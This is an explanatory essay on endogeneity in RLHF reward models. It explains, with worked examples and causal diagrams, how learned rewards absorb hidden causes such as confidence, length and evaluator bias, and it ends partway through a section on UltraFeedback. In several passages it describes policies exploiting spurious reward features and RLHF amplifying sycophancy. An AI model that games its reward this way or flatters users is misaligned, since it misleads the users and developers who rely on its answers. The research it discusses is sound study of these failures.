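# Endogeneity in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how learned rewards absorb hidden causes

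## What a reward model learns, and what endogeneity means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can choose between two answers. Developers collect many such choices, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People prefer answers for several reasons at once, and the score combines those reasons into a single number, so it is hard to say what the number measures. Economists face a closely related problem, which they call endogeneity, in data on wages and prices.

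### From comparisons to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure in three steps, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it that way. Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on good example answers. First, they collect comparisons by showing evaluators a prompt with two or more answers and asking them to pick the best one. Second, they fit the reward model to those choices. Third, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model without moving far from where it started.

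Data collection for a reward model can be modest in scale. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discuss one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The evaluator chose the second answer, which is correct, but also longer, more cautious and more courteous. The comparison label contains only the choice, not the reason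 for it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Write x for the prompt, A and B for two answers, and r(x, A) for the score of A. Then

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

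Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The loss on a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the evaluator actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons.

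A reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. If that number is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text, then fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers, as Liu and colleagues show. A model the size of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features. In practice, developers train the features along with the weights, so the match with textbook regression is loose, but it is close enough that the textbook warnings about coefficients apply.

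### What the comparisons leave open

Take any reward function r and add to it an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The new difference between two answers to the same prompt is

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The added amount cancels, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two functions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat such functions as equivalent and show that they also lead to the same optimal policy, so the ambiguity is harmless for training.

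The level does matter to anyone reading the scores. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer to a tax question does not show that the poem was better. Developers set the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, while *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled its scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Making the level meaningful requires more data than comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes additional labels that place single answers relative to fixed thresholds.

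If the added amount differs between the two answers, however, it does not cancel. Suppose all evaluators share a bias, such as a preference for confident phrasing. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that the reward function matching their comparisons is then the true reward plus this bias. Because the shared bias depends only on the prompt and the answer, the sum is itself an ordinary reward function, and nothing in it shows which part is bias. Biases that differ between evaluators also depend on who is judging. The model is not given that information, so a function of the prompt and answer cannot represent these biases.

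### The penalised objective

In the last step developers look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

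This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues build on. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r(x, y) / β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small component of it that nobody intended can become a dominant habit of the policy. If the starting model is equally likely to produce a confident and a plain version of an answer, and confident phrasing adds half a point of reward, the optimal policy with β = 1 produces the confident version 1.6 times as often as the plain one. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 148.

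Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The difficulty remains, because the policy contains an implicit reward, and whatever the comparisons mix together ends up in that reward. The implicit reward equals, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's.

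### Endogeneity

The standard setting in econometrics is a line:

y = bx + e.

Here y is an outcome, x an explanatory variable, b the effect on y of raising x by one unit, and e everything else that influences y. Fan and Liao (2014), in *Endogeneity in High Dimensions*, give the usual definition: x is endogenous when it correlates with e, and exogenous otherwise. The damage is easy to compute. With enough data, the slope from an ordinary least-squares regression settles at

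cov(x, y) / var(x) = b + cov(x, e) / var(x).

If x and e are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and the slope is b. Otherwise the slope differs from b by an amount that more data will not reduce.

Let y be how strongly an evaluator favours an answer and x its length, and suppose length has no effect whatever, so that b = 0. Accuracy does have an effect, of one unit per standard deviation, but nobody recorded it, so it sits inside e. If length and accuracy correlate at 0.5, the regression credits length with half a unit per standard deviation. This is omitted-variable bias. The residuals of the regression give no warning either, because least squares makes them uncorrelated with x by construction, whether or not the true e is. (In a logistic model the formula is less tidy, and omitting a cause shrinks the other coefficients somewhat even when it is uncorrelated with them.)

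Kashyap (2022), in *Are Instrumental Variables Really That Instrumental?*, lists three classic sources of endogeneity. The most familiar is an omitted variable. People with more schooling earn more, partly because many come from families that would have helped them into good jobs anyway. The second is measurement error. If people misremember how much they exercise, a survey will understate the effect of exercise on their health, because the error in x becomes part of e. The third is causation that runs both ways. In an example from *Back to Feedback* (2025), job training affects a worker's earnings, but past earnings also affect who signs up for training.

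All three have counterparts in preference data. Developers usually don't record accuracy. When they do measure a property such as politeness, they often rely on a rough estimate from another model. And Stiennon and colleagues describe collecting further comparisons on the newly trained policy's answers, so earlier choices shape the answers that evaluators see later.

Having many features makes the problem worse. Fan and Liao argue that among thousands of explanatory variables, some will correlate with e by accident. They simulated how endogenous variables affect a standard method for selecting the variables that matter. The simulation had 200 observations and 50 candidate variables. Five had a real effect, and the other 45 had none but were designed to correlate with e. At a light setting, the method kept all five real variables and about 35 irrelevant ones. A setting strict enough to keep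 fewer than three irrelevant variables also dropped more than one of the real ones. A reward model is a different kind of estimator, so these numbers do not carry over, but with 4,096 features, some could easily correlate with e by accident too.

### Confounding, spurious correlation, causal misidentification

Papers on reward models seldom use the word endogeneity, and a contrast drawn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) may help explain why. Econometricians mostly work with existing data in which people made their own choices, whereas reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had a simulator in which they could try any action. Human comparisons are much more like the econometricians' data, but the people who work with them came largely from reinforcement learning and use its terms.

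"Confounding" is the closest of these. A confounder influences both which answers people compare and how they judge them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. If the dataset does not identify the experts, their expertise is an omitted variable and jargon becomes endogenous. An unrecorded confounder therefore produces endogeneity, but measurement error can also produce it without a confounder. Papers often use the term more loosely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies "confound" to the conditions under which evaluators work. Stiennon and colleagues call summary length a "confounding factor", even though they could measure it. When they adjusted for length, the preference for their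 model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5%, to roughly 65%.

A "spurious correlation" is a pattern in which some property predicts the evaluator's choice without contributing to the quality the developer has in mind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the term for what a policy exploits when it earns reward without improving, and *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives length, bullet points and a confident tone as examples. The term covers two situations that call for different remedies. Length may predict choices only because longer answers tend to be more accurate, which is endogeneity in the strict sense. Or evaluators may like length itself. In that case, length does cause the choice, and a regression could estimate its effect without bias, but the developer did not want to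 reward it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use "causal misidentification" to describe a trained reward model that relies on spurious features instead of the true causes. "Causal confusion" and "reward confusion" mean much the same. Endogeneity can cause this, but a model can also rely on the wrong feature when its input contains every relevant cause.

### Predicting a choice and explaining it

We can ask whether a reward score predicts which answer people will choose, and whether it predicts how their choice would change if one property of an answer changed while the rest stayed fixed. Only the second question is causal. In the South African example, the first question is whether the score favours the Ramaphosa answer. The second is whether the evaluator would still have chosen that answer without the advice to check a recent source, which we cannot determine from the original comparison.

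Prediction is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to discard the weaker half of a batch of answers, drawn from the same model that supplied the training pairs, needs only the usual correlations to hold. Optimising a policy is different because it changes the answers. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the reward model learned a conditional probability, and the policy uses it as though it were the effect of an intervention.

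Simulated robot tasks show most clearly how much the two questions can differ, because the true reward is known. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic preferences for each of three tasks. The models' input included everything needed to work out the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
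|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed gap between spoon and mouth when it should have used the distance. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the mouth, but the signed gap turns negative once the spoon passes it, so a spoon behind the patient's head received a higher reward than one in the mouth.

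The effect is smaller with text, at least in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment. They generated preference labels from a known formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two properties correlated in the training data. At a training correlation of 0.6, the reward model's accuracy was 67.8% on new pairs of the same kind and 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was reversed. The training correlation doesn't explain all of that drop, because the accuracy of a reward model trained on uncorrelated properties also fell, from 69.3% to 64.5%. But the gap widened steadily as the training correlation rose, and the correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which they drew their examples.

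Developers commonly report accuracy on unseen comparisons, and sometimes on unseen evaluators. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors who supplied their training data and 69.6% of the choices of contractors who did not. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the models predicted their choices nearly as well as one could hope. But if both groups favored confident phrasing, that shared preference would have raised both figures.

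## Write down the causes that may be mixed in the score

Test accuracy cannot reveal a taste that all the evaluators share, so someone has to list the possible causes of the score before interpreting it. A causal diagram is a convenient way to write the list. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, while everything else stays fixed, would change the second. Leaving out an arrow is usually a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect.

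### A diagram of one judgement

The simplest useful diagram has three parts: the prompt, the pair of answers and the evaluator's preference. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) takes the pair of answers as the treatment, in the medical-trial sense, and the preference as the outcome. The prompt is either background or a confounder, and it can be a confounder when people like the medical experts judge answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a step between the answers and the preference, in which the evaluator privately assigns a reward to each answer, and the choice depends on the difference between the two rewards.

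An answer can be accurate, confident and polite all at once, so a diagram that treats it as one block can't show which property the evaluator responded to. The next step is to split the answer into properties such as accuracy, confidence (how sure the wording sounds), politeness, and familiarity (how closely the answer resembles things the evaluator has read before).

```
                   ┌─→ accuracy ────┐
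                   ├─→ confidence ──┤
prompt ─→ answer ──┤                ├─→ perception ─→ choice ─→ learned score
                   ├─→ politeness ──┤
                   └─→ familiarity ─┘
```

The second answer in the comparison has the same arrows, and both sets lead to the choice. The last arrow stands for training. After training, the reward model computes its score from only the text of the prompt and the answer. The table adds the influences missing from the drawing and marks what the reward model can read.

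| Part of the diagram | What determines it | Can the reward model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The person asking | Yes |
| Answer | The prompt and whoever or whatever wrote the answer | Yes |
| Accuracy | The prompt, the answer and the facts | Only as far as the model knows the facts |
| Confidence, politeness | The wording | Yes |
| Familiarity | The wording and the evaluator's past reading | Only what is familiar to people in general |
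| Perception | The four properties and the evaluator's knowledge and mood | No |
| Choice | The perception of both answers | During training only |

An answer's accuracy depends on the question. "Jacob Zuma" is correct if the question asks who was South Africa's president in 2010, but not if it asks who is president today. Perceived accuracy needs its own place in the diagram because evaluators judge accuracy rather than observe it. Confident wording can lead them to the same choice either by persuading them that the answer is correct or simply by being enjoyable to read.

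Two routes connect confidence to the choice. The first runs forward from confidence through perception to the choice, and this is the effect of confidence. The second runs back from confidence to the answer, then through accuracy and perception to the choice. A writer who knows a fact tends both to get it right and to state it firmly, so accuracy and confidence occur together even if neither causes the other. Rewriting an answer to sound more confident affects the choice only through the first route, but a reward model that cannot detect accuracy learns from both routes together.

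Published diagrams differ mainly in what they leave out. The diagram in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has no arrow from spurious properties, such as length or formatting, to the true reward, which depends only on the query and on properties like factuality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does draw an arrow from spurious properties, but to the learned reward. The two are compatible because the first shows what the score should depend on and the second shows what ordinary training produces. Neither includes an evaluator whose taste might differ from the intended quality. An earlier diagram, in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), allows for this by including the annotators' unobserved bias and noise as a term separate from length, which it treats as a confounding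 factor.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. To keep the arithmetic simple, evaluators rate single answers instead of comparing two. Their ratings S follow

S = 1.0A + 0.2C + noise,

where A is accuracy and C is confidence. Both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the noise is unrelated to either. Evaluators care mostly about accuracy, but one extra unit of confidence adds 0.2 to the rating even when accuracy stays the same.

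Suppose a linear reward model can read C but not A. With enough data, its coefficient on confidence settles at

0.2 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The 0.2 is the effect of confidence on the evaluators. The 0.5 comes from accuracy, because answers that are one unit more confident are, on average, half a unit more accurate, and each unit of accuracy adds 1.0 to the score.

As a forecast, 0.7 is correct. Another answer drawn from the same source that is one unit more confident than average will, on average, be rated 0.7 higher. But if someone rewrites an existing answer to be two units more confident without changing its content, its accuracy stays the same. The predicted score rises by 1.4, while the human rating rises by only 0.4.

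Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. If the noise has variance 1, the standard error of the coefficient is about 0.13 with 100 ratings, 0.013 with 10,000 and 0.0013 with a million. The estimate converges to 0.7, which is not the true causal effect.

Nor would a cleverer analysis of the same two columns, confidence and rating, recover the 0.2. If all the quantities are normally distributed, at least two other sets of evaluators would produce exactly the same data:

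- Evaluators who ignore accuracy and value confidence at 0.7, with noise of variance 1.75.
- Evaluators who ignore confidence and value accuracy at 1.0, where accuracy and confidence correlate at 0.7 and the noise has variance 1.24.

After the rewrite, the first group would raise its ratings by 1.4 and the second would not change its ratings. No statistic computed from confidence and ratings can tell these groups apart, because the joint distribution of the two variables is identical in both groups. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that, without further assumptions, neither more data nor a larger model can turn associations into the effect of an intervention. Different data would help, such as ratings of the rewritten answers.

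### Two faults, four cases

The coefficient of 0.7 reflects two faults. The evaluators reward confidence for its own sake, although the developer wants accuracy and did not ask them to. The model also has no measure of accuracy, so its coefficient on confidence includes accuracy's effect. Either fault can occur without the other.

| Does the model read accuracy? | Evaluators | Coefficient on C | Change in score when C rises by 2 | Change in human rating |
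|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Biased | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| No | Unbiased | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Yes | Biased | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Yes | Unbiased | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who blames the evaluators might retrain them until they ignore confidence. The coefficient would fall only from 0.7 to 0.5, because the remaining 0.5 never came from their taste. Giving the model a perfect measure of accuracy would lower the coefficient to 0.2. Better estimation cannot remove that 0.2, because it correctly measures the evaluators' taste for confidence. Developers can address omitted-variable bias with better measurements or different answers to compare, but for evaluator bias they need different instructions, different evaluators, or an explicit decision to subtract part of what evaluators reward.

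The last two columns also suggest a way to tell the faults apart. If a rewrite changes the score more than it changes people's judgments, the model has attributed something to the wrong cause. If people's judgments change even though the rewrite leaves the intended quality the same, the bias is in those judgments.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses evaluator bias largely in isolation. It defines agreement separately from accuracy, and treats sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies. Its reward function takes the whole prompt and answer as input, so the theory does not depend on the model overlooking some property of the text. The paper traces a learned preference for agreement to labellers who favour it. It calls a systematic tilt in a learned reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". That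 is accurate, but the feedback distribution reflects more than what evaluators like. When evaluators are unbiased and the reward model does not take accuracy into account, the reward still tilts towards confidence by 0.5 because of which answers the evaluators happened to see.

Real reward models probably measure accuracy imperfectly, since the language models they are built on get many facts right and others wrong. Suppose a reward model measures accuracy with an unrelated error of variance 0.75. With biased evaluators, its coefficient on confidence is then 0.45, halfway between the 0.2 it would have with a perfect measure of accuracy and the 0.7 it would have with none.

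The ideal score gives confidence a coefficient of zero, but it still correlates with confidence at 0.5 because accurate answers tend to sound more confident. A scatter plot of scores against confidence or length therefore does not show that the model relies on either. Yang and colleagues ask that the reward be insensitive to spurious factors, as the ideal score is, but they write this condition as statistical independence, which would rule out the ideal score.

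### Adding politeness and familiarity

Politeness (P) and familiarity (F) enter the equation as further terms. Again purely for illustration, let

S = 1.0A + 0.2C + 0.3P + 0.1F + noise,

with every property at variance 1. Confidence still correlates with accuracy at 0.5. It also correlates with politeness at −0.4, since courteous answers often hedge, and with familiarity at 0.3. No other pair correlates. A model that reads only confidence now learns

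0.2 + 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.61.

Each omitted cause changes the credit given to confidence by its own effect on the score times its correlation with confidence. These contributions can have opposite signs, and here the one from politeness offsets some of the credit for accuracy that is wrongly given to confidence.

Adding politeness to the model raises its coefficient on confidence from 0.61 to 0.83, further from the true 0.2. Politeness gets a coefficient of 0.55 instead of its true 0.3, even though it is uncorrelated with accuracy overall. This happens because politer answers usually sound less confident, so when one sounds as confident as a less polite answer, something else must have raised its confidence, and often that is accuracy. Among equally confident answers, the politer ones are therefore more accurate on average. The larger model predicts ratings better but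 overstates the effect of confidence more. Adding causes one at a time is safe only if someone has considered the ones still missing.

Familiarity also differs between evaluators, so a reward model that sees only text can learn only its average, and the rest looks like noise.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar plausibly suggest that professional topics draw formal answers and that complete answers are rarely succinct. Other correlations are harder to guess. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked the models separately for a yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable link with length, so the correlation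 depends on how one measures sycophancy. If evaluators like agreement and the reward model cannot detect it, a correlation of this kind would make shortness look more attractive than it is.

### When the data are choices instead of ratings

Reward models usually learn from choices, using the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model, and this changes the calculation. Let A and C now be the differences in accuracy and confidence between two answers, again with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The evaluator's hidden preference for the first answer is 1.0A + 0.2C + noise, and the evaluator chooses that answer whenever this value is positive.

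The data contain only the sign of the leaning, so it has no natural unit. Logistic regression sets the unit by fixing the variance of the noise at 3.29 (that is, π²/3). If the model cannot read accuracy, the part of accuracy that confidence doesn't predict joins the noise. That part has variance 0.75, so the true noise variance becomes 4.04. The model still treats it as 3.29, and its coefficient shrinks to compensate. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, combines this rescaling with the ordinary omitted-variable bias in one formula, which here gives

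(0.2 + 1.0 × 0.5) × √(3.29 / 4.04) ≈ 0.63.

So the linear model's 0.7 becomes about 0.63. A slightly different approximation in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014) gives 0.62.

If accuracy and confidence were uncorrelated, a linear model given only confidence would correctly learn 0.2, but the logistic model would learn only about 0.18. The shrinkage grows with the strength of the omitted cause. Mood simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations each, with two uncorrelated causes whose coefficients were 1 and 2. Omitting the second cause reduced the average estimate for the first to 0.61. Random assignment does not prevent this shrinkage. In Matthews and Badi's simulation of two million observations, a randomly assigned treatment had a true coefficient of 0.5, but omitting two strong covariates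 reduced the estimate to 0.21.

How much this matters depends on how the coefficient will be used. When the omitted cause is uncorrelated with the included ones, the rescaling doesn't change the signs of the remaining coefficients, and Cramer (2006) points out in *Robustness of Logit Analysis* that it also preserves their relative sizes. In Cramer's simulations, the average effect on the probability of the outcome barely changes either. Removing an equally important, uncorrelated cause lowered the coefficient from 1.00 to 0.66, while the average effect stayed at 0.129. Mood interprets the smaller coefficient as applying to the population on average and the larger one as applying to cases that share the same value of the omitted cause.

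The rescaling does the most harm in comparisons between datasets. Two groups of evaluators may be equally swayed by confident wording, but if one group also responds strongly to unrecorded causes, its coefficient on confidence will be smaller. Someone comparing the two reward models could wrongly conclude that this group is less swayed by confident wording. Ratios of coefficients within each model are safer to compare, provided that the unrecorded causes do not correlate with the features in the ratio.

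### Features that are partly legitimate

In the example, confidence was plainly unwanted, but length is harder to classify. Srivastava et al. and Yang et al. both list it as spurious, and Yang et al. note that a mathematical solution gets no better when only its length changes. But an answer to a tax question may be longer because it covers the exceptions.

Lamparth and colleagues propose calling a feature spurious if the expected true reward no longer depends on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. Length usually counts as relevant under this definition, because longer answers can be more comprehensive. But length also goes together with hedging, sycophancy and padding, so its coefficient mixes wanted and unwanted influences. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition classifies each feature as either relevant or spurious and cannot divide length between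 the two.

Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on what else is in the diagram. If comprehensiveness is included as a separate feature, length may become spurious, because people may not want the longer of two equally comprehensive answers. This is a good reason to write down the mechanism, "length, because it covers more", instead of the surface feature alone. If a score has no other measure of coverage, removing the whole effect of length will also remove some of the intended quality.

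Sometimes a feature is desirable only up to a point, and that point depends on the task. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the reward depends on the squared distance between a response's conciseness and an ideal level, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. A linear coefficient fitted to both tasks together could be near zero even though conciseness matters in each. Similarly, if the developer wants an assistant to sound sure when it is right and hesitant when it is not, the value of confidence depends on accuracy, so no single coefficient for confidence is correct.

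Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends partly on the developer's aims. Given the same comparisons, someone building a customer-service assistant may count the 0.3 for politeness as quality, while someone building a fact-checking tool may count it as evaluator bias. The comparisons cannot distinguish the two, because a bias that every evaluator shares looks just like reward. *BA-DPO* treats the choice as a normative decision.

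## When preference data can separate the causes

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it. In the worked example, confidence and ratings alone did not identify the effect of confidence. It makes sense to check what a dataset can identify before considering its size.

### The pair as a treatment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar approach this with the potential outcomes framework from medical statistics. A patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and researchers observe only one of them. In preference data, the treatment is the prompt X together with the two answers, Y and Y'. The outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the evaluator chose Y and 0 otherwise. The potential outcome L(x; y, y') is the choice an evaluator would make if given prompt x and answers y and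 y'. Each evaluator has a potential choice for every possible prompt and pair of answers, but the dataset contains only one or a few of these choices.

In the South African example, the choice that the evaluator would have made without the advice to check a recent source is a potential outcome that nobody observed. The quantity to estimate is E[L(x; y, y')], the share of evaluators who would choose y if all of them judged this pair. Three assumptions are enough:

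- Consistency: L = L(X; Y, Y'). The recorded label is the choice that the evaluator would make whenever given those texts. This fails if something else affects the choice, such as a run of terrible answers just before.
- Unconfoundedness: L(x; y, y') is independent of (X, Y, Y'). Knowing which texts evaluators received gives no information about how they would judge any pair. The assumption concerns who judges which texts, not what the texts contain.
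- Positivity: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y') < 1 for all texts. Every prompt and pair has some chance of appearing.

The argument then takes two steps:

Preference data can separate the effect of the text from hidden causes, such as an annotator's tastes, when prompts and responses are assigned to annotators at random. Let L(x; y, y') be the label an annotator would give if shown prompt x and responses y and y', and let L be the label recorded for the assigned texts X, Y and Y'. Then E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L(x; y, y') | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']. The first equality holds because random assignment makes the texts independent of the labels annotators would give. The second holds if the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to the texts shown. The last expression contains only observed quantities, so it can be estimated from the data for any combination of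 texts that had a chance of being assigned.

The first step averages over only the evaluators who received these texts, instead of all evaluators. Unconfoundedness makes these evaluators representative of the rest, and positivity ensures that there are some. The second step replaces the potential choice with the recorded one, which consistency allows. The result is the share of these evaluators who chose one text over the other, which can be calculated from the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of this share equal the difference in reward between the two texts.

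Without unconfoundedness, a reward model can favour an answer that most evaluators would reject. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of evaluators are medical experts, and that 80% of the experts but only 30% of the others prefer an answer full of jargon. If everyone judged the pair, 40% would choose the jargon. But if evaluators write their own prompts, and experts write three quarters of the prompts like this one, 67.5% of the recorded choices will favour the jargon. The estimated reward of the jargon answer minus that of the other is then +0.73 instead of −0.41.

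Assigning prompts at random would fix this. Recording who is an expert, estimating the share within each group and weighting the groups correctly would also work, but only if both groups judged such pairs. When evaluators' aims fully determine the prompts they write, as in one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simulations with helpfulness and harmlessness, evaluators with different aims never judge the same kind of prompt.

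### From whole texts to features

For whole texts, positivity is hopeless. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^300 sequences of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber any dataset, and often only one person judges each pair. (On paper the condition may even hold for the answers, because a language model can give every string some tiny probability. That is little comfort to someone with 30,000 comparisons.)

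Holding the whole text fixed causes a further problem, which Gui and Veitch (2022) illustrate with emails in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. To find out whether politeness brings a faster reply, an analyst needs to compare polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike. Adjusting for the full text rules out this comparison, because the text determines whether an email is polite, so no rude email has the same text as a polite one. Gui and Veitch instead train a model to predict each email's response time if it is polite and if it is rude, then adjust for these two predictions. This requires only that emails with similar predictions include both polite and rude ones. That condition can still fail, for instance if every complaint is rude, but the analyst can check whether it holds.

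Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also replace the text with something smaller. They assume that a list of features captures everything in the text that affects the reward. Some features, Z^X, belong to the prompt, such as its topic. Others, Z^T, belong to the answer in the light of the prompt, such as correctness, length and style. Two new conditions then take the place of positivity over texts:

- Latent sufficiency: R(x, y) = R(z^X, z^T). Answers with the same features, to prompts with the same features, receive the same reward.
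- Latent overlap: 0 < P(Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z'^T = z'^T) < 1. Every combination of prompt features and the two answers' features has some chance of appearing.

Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, they give

E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L | Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z'^T = z'^T].

One can now predict the choice for an unseen pair by looking up pairs with the same features and counting how often each answer was chosen. Four topics and five yes-or-no properties for each answer give 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 combinations. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons would contain about ten of each combination if they were evenly spread, which they rarely are.

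The same conditions identify the effect of a single feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define this effect as the probability that evaluators prefer an answer with the feature to one without it when all other features match, averaged over those other features. A value of 50% means no effect on average. If politeness matters more in customer service than in tax advice, its average effect depends on the weights the analyst chooses for each.

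A longer list of features makes sufficiency more plausible but overlap less so. Five yes-or-no properties have 32 combinations, while 20 have over a million. Developers get around this by assuming a functional form. If the features' effects add up, a regression can estimate each one without data on every combination, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. But the estimates then rely on the assumption in place of data, and the assumption is wrong for a feature like conciseness, whose best level depends on the task.

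### When a cause is missing from the list

Both conditions come from political science. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, randomly assigned biographies of political candidates to respondents and estimated which features of a biography won support. Respondents penalised lawyers and rewarded military service. Fong and Grimmer proved that random assignment of texts identifies such effects, provided that the features capture everything in the text that matters and every combination of them occurs.

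That assumption is strong. Fong and Grimmer concluded in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023) that randomising texts is not sufficient to isolate the effect of one feature when others are unmeasured. For example, a study of how negative campaign advertisements affect turnout might randomly assign who sees which advertisements. This makes the groups of viewers similar, but the negative advertisements may still differ from the others in other ways. If they more often tell people where to vote, the estimated effect of negativity will include the effect of that information. To rule this out, an analyst must assume either that the unmeasured features have no effect or that they are independent of the measured one.

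The worked example has the same problem. Randomly assigning answers to evaluators would solve the problem of the medical experts, but it would leave the worked example's coefficient on confidence at 0.7, because the confident answers are more accurate no matter who reads them.

Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments from two leading political science journals. Their percentages imply that 29 had designs in which an unmeasured feature could explain the result. In 47, each condition used only one text, so the estimated effect might not hold for other texts even if the comparison was unconfounded. Designers of preference experiments can easily make the same two mistakes.

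Nobody can list every cause of a preference or label every answer for each one, so researchers have proposed methods that learn the features from the data. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) uses generative models to improve causal inference from texts. A learned list of features can still include spurious ones or omit real causes.

A developer can partly test sufficiency by comparing two answers to the same prompt that match on every listed feature. If the list is sufficient, their rewards should be equal and evaluators should split evenly between them. If 80% of evaluators prefer the same answer, the list is missing something. An even split is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because evaluators' opposing preferences about a missing feature may cancel out.

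### Correlated causes in UltraFeedback

Overlap can also be present but thin, as in an experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar in which the reward gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each answer has scores from 0 to 5 for these and other qualities. In each pair, the answer with the higher reward was always labeled as preferred, with ties broken at random. The four training sets, each with 15,000 pairs, differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between two answers correlated with the gap in instruction-following. The reward models received the texts but not the scores.

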